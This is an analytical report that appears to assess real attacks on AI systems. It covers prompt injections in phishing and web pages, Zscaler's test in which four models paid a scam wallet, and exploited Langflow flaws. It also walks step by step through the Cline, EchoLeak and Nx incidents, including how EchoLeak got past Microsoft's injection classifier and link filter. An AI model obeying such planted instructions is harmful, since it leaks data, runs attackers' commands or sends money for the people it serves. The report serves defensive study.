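Security companies can see some of what the archive lacks. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. In September, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a hacking group that had put a prompt injection about nuclear weapons in a malicious script, presumably to make an AI model refuse to analyse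 the file. Unit 42 observed someone using an injection to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, OffSeq's summary of Unit 42's findings, calls this the first known case.

Other reports describe attackers with more serious aims than pranks. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

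These reports show that criminals, a hacking group and site owners playing jokes have all tried prompt injection. We can't estimate from them how common such attacks are, because security companies publish the interesting cases, usually without saying how many emails or files they examined, and they sell protection against what they find.

### A scam page and its wallet

The company Zscaler provided unusually good evidence on how attempted attacks differ from successful ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented in July. In both, the attackers first manipulated search results to make AI agents more likely to find their sites.

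One site imitated the documentation of a Python library. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a way to pay, and tried it with 26 models in a test environment. With 4 of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, the agent paid for the fake key. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the false DeBank site to be legitimate when they couldn't compare it with the real one. No model made this mistake when it could compare them.

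These payments were demonstrations, because Zscaler ran the agent itself. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested, SC Media reported. This is fairly good evidence that no agent had paid the requested price into that wallet when someone checked it. An agent could still have paid a different amount if the attacker had changed the price. The money could also have come from human developers, whom the same site tried to cheat, or from something unrelated.

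Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The OECD labels this summary AI-generated. Anyone who counted harmful incidents from such entries would include this one, although the payment records don't support the claim of losses.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that payments of $1 to $5 are meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. At such low prices, the attacker would need many victims. If 4 in every 26 visiting agents paid $3, earning $3,000 would take about 6,500 visits from agents that are able to pay. Few agents may have been able to pay in July 2026, which could explain why the wallet shows no matching payments.

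### An attack that needs no gradients

Prompt injection confirms the older finding that attackers prefer easy methods. They copied familiar phrases, hid text with ordinary web design and used existing tricks to rank higher in search results. Almost all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are just instructions for the model to do something else, and writing one takes less skill than blurring a logo.

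But attackers do target the model itself through prompt injection, which anyone who can write a sentence can try. The older finding made it easy to think that they would leave the model alone, because attacking it seemed to require difficult mathematics. Claim (a), that academic attacks are rare in practice, therefore holds up much better for invisible changes to images than for prompt injection. Pranksters, advertisers, fraudsters and at least one hacking group now attempt prompt injection, although the web scans and the Zscaler case contain no confirmed theft from a victim.

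Google expects attempts to become more frequent and sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more on an attacker's behalf and attackers can use AI to automate their work. This is plausible, since a scam like the fake licence key becomes worthwhile only once enough agents can spend money.

Neither the web scans nor the phishing study can rule out more technical attacks. Researchers have published methods for computing injections with gradients, and the results can look like meaningless strings of characters, which a search for "ignore previous instructions" wouldn't find. But attackers have little reason to use these methods while a plainly worded page can still get 4 of 26 models to pay.

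## Disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities in AI software

Web scans and phishing samples contain what attackers write, but little evidence of how they break into servers. Public vulnerability records contain more. When someone finds a flaw in software, its developers or the maintainers of a vulnerability database usually publish an advisory describing it. CISA and several companies also keep lists of the flaws that attackers have used. Both kinds of record are relevant to claim (b), that attackers reach AI applications mostly through ordinary software.

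### The kinds of flaw that people report

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention language models or related products. They found no new type of code weakness. The advisories had 99 different Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) labels, and the ten most common all describe mistakes that programmers were making long before language models.

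| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |
| Text-matching patterns that can take extremely long to run (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Resources handed out without a limit (CWE-770) | 12 |
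| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

The absence of new weaknesses is less surprising because whoever labels an advisory picks from an existing list, and would probably give a new kind of mistake the closest old label. The researchers also judged that 35 of the 295 advisories found by the keyword search were about packages that have little to do with AI.

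They then read a random 100 of the other 260 advisories and sorted them using OWASP's 2025 list of risks. Supply chain problems appeared in 44%, excessive agency (a model having more freedom or permissions than it should) in 20%, and prompt injection in 18%. An advisory could have more than one label, and 37 did.

The supply chain figure is hard to interpret because OWASP's category is about compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, but the advisories counted in it include services with no login and third-party integrations that allow command injection. Most packages in such a database are components that other people build into their products, so almost any flaw in them could count as a supply chain risk. The prompt injection figure is more informative, because 13 of the 18 advisories with that label also involved excessive agency or unsafe handling of the model's output. This means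 that in most of them the injection was only the first step.

### Flaws that need the model

Ma and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only by going through a model. They started with 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five researchers then worked out how each attack would proceed. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities (1.4%) required the attacker to go through a model, compared with 11 of 1,229 in an earlier dataset.

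| What the program does with the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Runs it as code | 20 |
| Runs it as a query | 7 |
| Uses it to decide on a tool call | 7 |
| Displays it | 4 |
| Parses it | 3 |

Of 2,888 flaws in components that AI developers use, 41 (1.4%) needed a language model, and the other 98.6% were conventional. However, the researchers classed 2,772 of the flaws as unrelated to language models, and the same 41 make up 35% of the remaining 116. The 1.4% figure is useful to someone who has to patch every component on a server, while the 35% figure is closer to what someone needs when reviewing the part of an application that uses a language model. Both figures could be a little low, because the researchers left out cases with too little evidence.

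This also helps explain why Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in as many as 18% of their sample. They chose advisories that mention language models and counted any in which prompt injection played a part, even if the attack didn't depend on it.

The 41 flaws are good evidence for claim (c), that some attacks need both a model-level step and a software flaw. Twenty-one of them (51.2%) had a critical rating, a larger share than among the other vulnerabilities in the comparison. This is roughly as expected, because almost half of the 41 let an attacker run code, and such flaws get high scores however the attacker reaches them.

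Flaws that depend on the language model may also be harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair program and language model. On average, a combination fixed 26% of the 41 flaws that depend on the model, compared with 37% of the 75 other flaws in language-model software. The most common failure was a patch that kept the program working but still let some attacks through. The developers' own fixes were also longer for flaws that depend on the model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others.

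I wouldn't expect the gap to be permanent, though, and neither should a company planning its repairs.

The strongest combination, the repair program OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 flaws (54%) and 42 of the other 75 (56%). The averages also include GPT-4o, a 2024 model that fixed very few flaws of either kind.

### What the records leave out

An advisory usually tells users which version to install. A model that sometimes obeys an instruction hidden in a manual doesn't fit this format well. The same instruction may work one time in ten, and there may be no version of the model that reliably ignores it. Piao and colleagues also found that many vendors don't accept reports of some model-level attacks. So the databases mostly record mistakes in code, which partly explains why they list few model-related flaws.

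A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that c conventional flaws and m model-related flaws exist, and that the databases record a fraction p of the first and q of the second. Then:

conventional share of the records = cp / (cp + mq)

If there were 500 conventional flaws and 500 model-related ones, and the databases recorded half of the conventional flaws but only one in 50 of the model-related ones, they would contain 250 conventional flaws and 10 model-related ones. Conventional flaws would then make up 96% of the records. For an even split to produce the 98.6% in Ma and colleagues' data, a conventional flaw would have to be about 70 times as likely as a model-related one to be recorded.

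Nobody knows the real ratio, but informal reports offer a rough check. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, only 320 of which were linked to a CVE. They read a sample of 753 posts and recorded each security issue. About 84% were in software, infrastructure or outside tools and services, and 16% were in models or data.

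Conventional issues are therefore a smaller majority in the discussions than in the vulnerability databases. This gives some support to claim (b), with two reservations. People who post on a site for sharing code will write mostly about code. The researchers also defined security broadly, and their largest group of issues was crashes and incompatible software, which few people would expect to get a CVE. Because of that broad definition, the figure of 320 out of 312,868 also makes the official records look worse than they are.

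Posts about models and data also rarely came with a good fix. Developers suggested safer prompts or content filters in about 4% of the sampled posts, and safeguards for data in less than 1%. A developer has less reason to publish an advisory without a fix to announce.

The databases also miss many conventional problems. If the shop leaves its admin page open or an employee reuses a password, no public database will list it, because nobody else uses the shop's application.

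### Attacks on Langflow

Records of exploitation are more direct evidence of what attackers do, and Langflow has an unusually long series of them. Langflow is an open-source tool, now owned by IBM, for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen that represent components such as a model, a document store or a database. The shop could have built its assistant this way.

The series starts with a flaw from April 2025. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), Langflow versions before 1.3.0 had a web address for checking Python code, and anyone who sent that address a suitable request could run code on the server without logging in. This was the only Langflow flaw known to have been exploited before 2026. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026), an article from the security company VulnCheck, reports eleven more exploited flaws by late August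 2026. CISA had put six of the twelve in its KEV catalogue by then.

| Added by CISA | Added to VulnCheck's own list | Vulnerability | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | 12 April 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication |
| 25 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection |
| 21 May 2026 | 23 January 2026 | CVE-2025-34291 | No proper check of where a request comes from |
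| 7 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | CVE-2026-55255 | Authorisation bypass |
| 21 July 2026 | 14 February 2026 | CVE-2026-0770 | Use of functions from an untrusted source |
| 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection |

CISA listed two of these flaws about four and five months after VulnCheck did, so a company that waits for CISA's catalogue may wait too long. Reports of attacks continued after August. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, at the start of September, and *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) described continuing attempts to exploit a critical flaw in October.

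#### Why one request was enough

Langflow runs workflows that its users design, including their Python code, so an attacker only needs to reach a function that already runs code. In the flaw that CISA added to its catalog in March 2026, this was the function that builds public workflows. It accepted Python code in the request and ran it with exec, without a sandbox (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). To exploit the August flaw, however, attackers had to combine several functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026).

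Langflow comes with its login switched off, and requiring one would have stopped some of the attacks. Security researcher Jim Sherlock, quoted in The Stack (2026), says this default is why an attacker could take over a machine with one request through CVE-2026-5027, a path traversal flaw in file uploads. The search engine Censys found about 7,000 Langflow servers reachable from the public internet, while VulnCheck puts the number with an unpatched flaw in the hundreds.

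Requiring a login doesn't protect the parts of an application that have to work without one. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login page, so the server has to send them to people who haven't logged in. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that versions before 1.7.1 didn't check the name of the requested picture, so an attacker could ask for a different file, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. With that key, they could make a valid token for any account, including the administrator's. A company that installs the update after such a theft also has to replace the key, or the attacker can still get in.

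None of these requests contains input for a model, and a Langflow server with no model connected would be just as exposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, lists four flaws that IBM announced more recently, on 28 October. One of them, CVE-2026-110193, lets a user get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands. This attack requires both the model and an account. Two of the other flaws require neither, and one of those lets an outsider run any code on the server, so an attacker who could choose would have little reason to use the assistant.

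#### What the attackers took

VulnCheck set up real, vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded what intruders did on them. One intruder used the upload flaw to get into a server on 20 May 2026, eight days after VulnCheck started it. Over the following days, the intruder installed remote-control software and a program that collects credentials. The program ran for about 20 seconds on 30 May and sent its results to an outside server. In its half-year report, VulnCheck says the intruders were probably looking for keys to services such as OpenAI and Claude.

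Another intruder broke into a server to mine cryptocurrency. They entered in April through the 2025 flaw, which Langflow's developers had fixed a year earlier, and started mining at the end of May. In June they switched off the server's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to install more software, and began scanning for other targets.

Trend Micro's *Cryptomining mit neuem Verbreitungsweg* analyses a cryptomining campaign that used CVE-2026-33017, and notes that the attackers delivered existing tools in a new way. Akamai found attackers using Langflow servers to build botnets, networks of hijacked machines that flood websites with traffic. These criminals would probably have taken any badly protected server, but AI servers differ from others because they often hold keys to paid model services, databases and company documents.

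The numbers are harder to interpret than the individual cases because they depend on how many decoys a company runs and how often the same script comes back. VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws on its decoys, while TrendAI (2026) captured 1,180 attempts on a single Langflow address in about 15 months. CrowdSec saw attempts to steal the signing key from 275 internet addresses in August, but most of the addresses it could examine belonged to one Amazon region in Dublin, so a single operator may have been behind many of them. CrowdSec also says it can't confirm that any of these attempts worked.

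In terms of the four stages, the attacks on the decoys succeeded technically but had no real victim. This is still stronger evidence than most of what we have for prompt injection on the public web.

### Ray clusters and model files

Attackers are targeting AI software other than Langflow. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the exploited flaws CISA added to its list in early September included one in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different companies' models.

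Ray, a program that spreads AI computing jobs over many machines, has a longer history of attacks. Its interface for submitting jobs runs the code it receives and doesn't require a login by default. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the missing login for seven months to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials on clusters open to the internet. Ray's developers disputed that the missing login (CVE-2023-48022) was a vulnerability, because they instruct users in the documentation to keep Ray on a closed network. Even a conventional weakness can be hard to classify when developers consider it part of the design. VulnCheck also lists Ray among the AI products with newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

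Malicious model files are a well-documented danger, but there is less evidence that they have caused harm. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times in the posts that Nguyen and colleagues read, often as a warning about pickle files. In 2024, researchers reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. Such a file does nothing until somebody loads it, and the number of files doesn't measure how many people did. Security scanners also flag some harmless model files, so counting their alerts would overstate the number of malicious ones.

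A compromised software package provides better evidence of harm. Attackers used a template injection flaw to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models. These versions secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Developers of projects that relied on the package, including the image generator ComfyUI, then found mining activity in their own applications. As with Langflow, the attackers didn't have to influence any model's answers.

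### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers don't use most of the flaws they hear about. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, which implies a total of around 35,000 CVEs.

The 1.4% compares two different groups of flaws, so it isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year, and attackers will start using some of this year's flaws later. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and has fallen mainly because people report many more flaws. Between the last two half-years, new CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that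 year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The falling ratio therefore doesn't mean companies face fewer attacks.

This base rate matters for claim (a), that attacks from the academic literature are rare in practice. Criminals have used only a few of the published model-level attacks, but they also don't exploit the great majority of conventional flaws, so it would be unfair to dismiss model-level attacks for that reason.

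AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws, or about 6%, while systems for managing website content, such as WordPress and its plugins, accounted for 163 (Garrity, 2026). To tell whether a flaw in AI software is more likely than others to attract attackers, we would also need to know how many flaws people found in AI products over the same months.

The lists of exploited flaws also share a bias with the advisories. CISA's catalogue contains only flaws that have a CVE. A decoy server records requests that arrive over the network, so it misses attacks that begin when an employee asks an assistant to summarise a poisoned document. If criminals were tricking companies' assistants in large numbers, these sources would record little of it. The records are strong evidence that attackers break into AI applications through ordinary software, but much weaker evidence that they mostly do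 so, as claim (b) says.

An average of 1.4% is a poor guide to any particular flaw. If the shop's assistant runs on a public Langflow server, the shop can expect attackers to try the next serious flaw, probably within weeks of someone publishing a working exploit. Putting the server behind a firewall, requiring a login and installing updates would block most of the attacks described here, whichever model the shop uses.

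## Incidents that combined prompt injection with software flaws

The attackers who broke into Langflow servers did not need a model. The attacker who compromised the coding tool Cline in February 2026 probably got in through a model, and the rest of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws. The 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues identified already establish claim (c), but a list of flaws can't show whether anyone outside a research team carries out such attacks or how they affect victims.

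### A stranger's issue title

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. Its developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. In December 2025 they set up an AI agent to write the first reply to new issues. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a prepared series of steps, called a workflow, on a temporary machine in response to an event. Each new issue started a workflow that put the issue's title into a prompt for Anthropic's model Claude.

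Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the workflow was dangerous because its settings let any GitHub user start it and let Claude run shell commands. A stranger could therefore write an instruction in an issue's title, and Claude might carry it out on Cline's machine.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher who blogs as adnanthekhan, found the flaw in late December and described it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on his own copy of the project by writing an issue title that falsely said a tool had failed and instructed Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline, but GitHub also uses such addresses for code in other people's copies of a project, so an outsider could have put the package there. The package contained a script that ran during installation, before Claude could look at it. Claude installed the package in every test.

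This alone would not have let an attacker publish anything. The workflow could read Cline's code and write replies to issues, and the only secret within its direct reach was a key for Anthropic's service. The rest of the attack needed no model:

1. GitHub keeps a cache of downloaded components so that workflows don't have to fetch them each time, and all workflows on a project's main branch share it. An attacker can't overwrite what is there, but can add more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the entries that nobody has used recently. GitHub used to do this once a day. Since November 2025 it has done it immediately, so the attack takes minutes.
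2. The attacker adds new entries under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looks for.
3. At about 2 am UTC, the release workflow loads the planted files and runs the attacker's code on a machine that holds the tokens for publishing Cline.

Cline released a test version every night, and the tokens for publishing it also worked for the ordinary version. The sites that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both versions.

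| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, and gets no useful answer to this or several later messages |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have Cline tokens that still work |
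| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, with one of the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, and then revokes the right token |

Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February. The token still active was for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline checked its work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list this one.

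The unauthorised version of Cline was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added line, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that can run commands and read files. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Socket, another security company, estimated that Cline usually has around 90,000 npm downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so the package seems to have gone to those who would have downloaded Cline anyway. Automated systems probably made some of the downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it was probably lower than 4,000.

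Cline compared every release from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. It also reports that nobody accessed user data. In the four stages from demonstration to harm, this was a successful attack with little documented harm beyond unwanted software and a clean-up. It could easily have been worse, because the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords, and Cline's extension for code editors, which most of its users have, updates itself automatically on many machines.

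### Whether the thief used the agent

It is uncertain whether the attacker used prompt injection in this case. Cline explains in its post-mortem how an attacker could have taken the tokens through the agent, but writes only that "a third party used the still-active token", without saying how that party got it. Khan thinks the agent is the most obvious way in but calls the intruder's first step unclear. He writes that the person who published the package had "presumably" exploited the same issue. The AI Incident Database's editors write in *Incident 1680* that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited prompt injection".

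Security companies also disagree about how the token was stolen. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method has not been publicly confirmed, while Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. Snyk's timing can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the agent by then. Anyone who used it to steal the token must have done so earlier.

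The failed nightly releases are the best evidence of what happened. Khan had published a tool called Cacheract that poisons GitHub caches. When it malfunctions, a workflow's last clean-up step fails without printing anything, and several of Cline's releases failed this way. The failures began more than a week before Khan published his article about the flaw, so the intruder hadn't learned of it there. They could have found it independently, because Aikido Security had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration.

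To poison the cache, the intruder first had to run code in one of Cline's workflows, and anyone with a GitHub account could do that through the agent. The intruder might have done so another way, though, and neither Cline nor Khan reproduces an issue title that the intruder used. It is reasonable to call this a probable combined attack, but the evidence is good for the software steps and only circumstantial for the prompt injection, which is the reason people cite the case.

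### An email that made Copilot leak

The steps in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, are known because the people who carried it out wrote them down. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only ask Copilot a question later.

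The email first had to get into the prompt. Copilot adds only the passages that seem relevant to a question, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers wrote a long email that looked like a set of staff guides, with sections on topics such as joining the company, common HR questions and taking leave. Every section repeated the same hidden request. A question about any of these topics was likely to bring the email into the prompt.

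Microsoft had a classifier meant to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the email's human recipient and never mentioning an AI. They asked for the most sensitive information in the context to be added to the end of a web address. They also prohibited any mention of the email itself, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it among its sources.

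Copilot obeyed, but its answer still had to leave the company. Microsoft had put two ordinary safeguards in the way:

- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, allows a writer to put a link's address directly after its text or on a separate line further down. The filter recognised only the first form. The researchers used the second, and they used it for an image, because a browser fetches images without waiting for a click.
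- The Copilot page had a content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which the browser may load things. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams address would fetch any page that a visitor named. The browser therefore asked Teams for the image, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the secret as part of the address. The attacker could then read the secret in the server's log.

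The researchers had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

An attack of this kind needs the model to read the email, pick out something valuable and write it into a web address. The other two steps exploit conventional flaws, an incomplete filter and a server that makes requests on a stranger's behalf. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies the second flaw as server-side request forgery. Without the Teams relay or something like it, the browser would have blocked the image, although the employee might still have clicked on a link.

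Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that Aim had reported it in time for Microsoft to fix it "before our customers were impacted". Three days after the disclosure, CISA listed exploitation as "none", according to the CVE-2025-32711 record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Microsoft is in a good position to know whether customers were affected, since stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but outsiders cannot verify its claim.

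EchoLeak was a demonstration, though readers could easily think attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a product, but they also note in their timeline that no one exploited it in the wild.

Severity scores don't help distinguish the two cases either. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that the damage stays within the vulnerable component and that the attacker can't alter any data. The official advisory for Cline's package, which thousands of machines downloaded, is rated "low".

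Microsoft's repairs blocked this attack but not others like it. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (June 2026) described another attack on Copilot, found by the security company Varonis. It combined prompt injection with flaws in the web software and could expose emails and authentication codes through specially made links. Microsoft has patched this vulnerability too.

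### Malware that used the victim's own AI tools

In the Nx compromise of August 2025, the attackers worked in the opposite direction, from ordinary software to a model. Nx is a tool for building and testing software, installed around six million times a week. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the incident for the company behind Nx, explains that the entry point was again a title written by a stranger.

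Nx had a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. It pasted each title into a shell command, so any commands in the title would run. The project also still had an old GitHub default that gave workflows permission to change the code. The attackers used this to start the publishing workflow with their own script, which sent them the npm token. On 26 August they published infected versions of several Nx packages, which were available for four hours according to Nx and just over five according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025).

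No model read the title at Nx, where a careless command passed it to the shell. Cline instead used an agent with shell access, which gave an attacker much the same result. Programmers have long known not to paste strangers' text into shell commands, but they may not recognise that letting such an agent read strangers' text is the same mistake. Cline now recognises this, and its post-mortem compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to the shell.

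The attack used an AI model after it had already compromised the victim's machine. When a developer installed an infected package, a script collected passwords, tokens and settings from the machine. It also looked for the command-line versions of three AI assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks switched off and asked for a list of files likely to contain something valuable, such as cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it had found to a new public page in the victim's GitHub account.

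Kurmi calls this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools. The malware was already running with the user's permissions and made its request just as the user would have, so the attack wasn't prompt injection.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, including over 2,000 different secrets that Wiz confirmed were real. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. As at Cline, tokens still worked after the first clean-up, with almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens valid more than a day after GitHub had taken down the pages that displayed them.

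The AI assistants contributed little to the attack. About half of the victims had one installed, and many of those weren't set up so that the malware could use them. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts to use Gemini failed because its default settings confine it to the current project folder. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The attackers kept rewriting their request during the attack. Wiz links one version, which presented the request as an authorised security test, to more refusals.

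Overall, the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files the search produced. If that count and the total of 2,000 stolen secrets cover roughly the same victims, the assistants accounted for less than 5% of the total. The attack would have done nearly all its damage without them, so it doesn't count as a combined attack.

In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM after finding a leaked key for the company's agent platform. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that relied on stolen credentials and loosened release rules, with no step that needed a model.

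### Demonstrations against coding and browser agents

Security researchers demonstrated many more chains in 2026. The one most like the Cline case came nine months after it, in November. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) started with a prompt injection in the workflow that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They escaped the agent's sandbox, read secrets from a program's memory and used cache poisoning to work towards the next release. Other demonstrations targeted agents on developers' own machines. Mozilla's 0DIN team tested a harmless-looking code repository against Claude Code, and eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes the
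 attack as a route to remote control of the machine. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Microsoft's development service could make an agent read sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Tenet Security showed how to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code, a method called "agentjacking" in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). In July, four teams broke AI agents within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. These demonstrations suggest that Cline's configuration was not just one company's mistake, but they don't add to the number of known attacks.

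### The steps side by side

| Case | Step | What the step needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | An issue title gets the agent to run a command | Model, plus overly broad tool permissions | Worked in Khan's tests, probable in the attack |
| Cline | Planted files replace the shared cache | Conventional flaw | Typical traces in failed releases |
| Cline | The release workflow exposes the publishing tokens | Conventional flaw | Someone had a token, but the route is unconfirmed |
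| Cline | A token still works after the clean-up | Human error | Cline confirms it |
| Cline | The token publishes an unauthorised package | Stolen credential | Confirmed, roughly 4,000 downloads, little known harm |
| EchoLeak | Copilot follows an email and writes a secret into an address | Model | Demonstrated |
| EchoLeak | The address gets past the link filter | Conventional flaw | Demonstrated |
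| EchoLeak | Teams passes the request to an outside server | Conventional flaw | Demonstrated, no known victims |
| Nx | A pull-request title runs as a command | Conventional flaw | Nx confirms it |
| Nx | The publishing workflow gives up the npm token | Conventional flaw, plus overly broad permissions | Nx confirms it |
| Nx | An infected package steals tokens and settings | Stolen credential | Confirmed, over 1,700 users harmed |
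| Nx | AI assistants search for more files | Model, but no prompt injection | Succeeded in under a quarter of cases |

In Cline and EchoLeak, the attacker needs the model for one step, in which it follows text the attacker wrote and takes an action the attacker couldn't take. Blocking any one of the later steps would also have stopped the attack, but tests are needed to show which defences do this reliably.

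We can't estimate how common combined attacks are from three cases. People wrote about each one at length because it seemed to be the first of its kind, so the selection is also unusual. A company that loses a few files through its AI assistant has little reason to publish a detailed account.

An organisation may not know that it has been attacked. Wiz contacted more than 50 organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority hadn't heard that they were victims, although their secrets had been on public pages. Khan noticed the strange failures at Cline because he was already checking its workflows for signs of intruders. If the thief had kept the token and never published anything, the only trace of the theft might have been a log entry. An attack like EchoLeak would be even harder to notice, because the victim would see at most a broken image.

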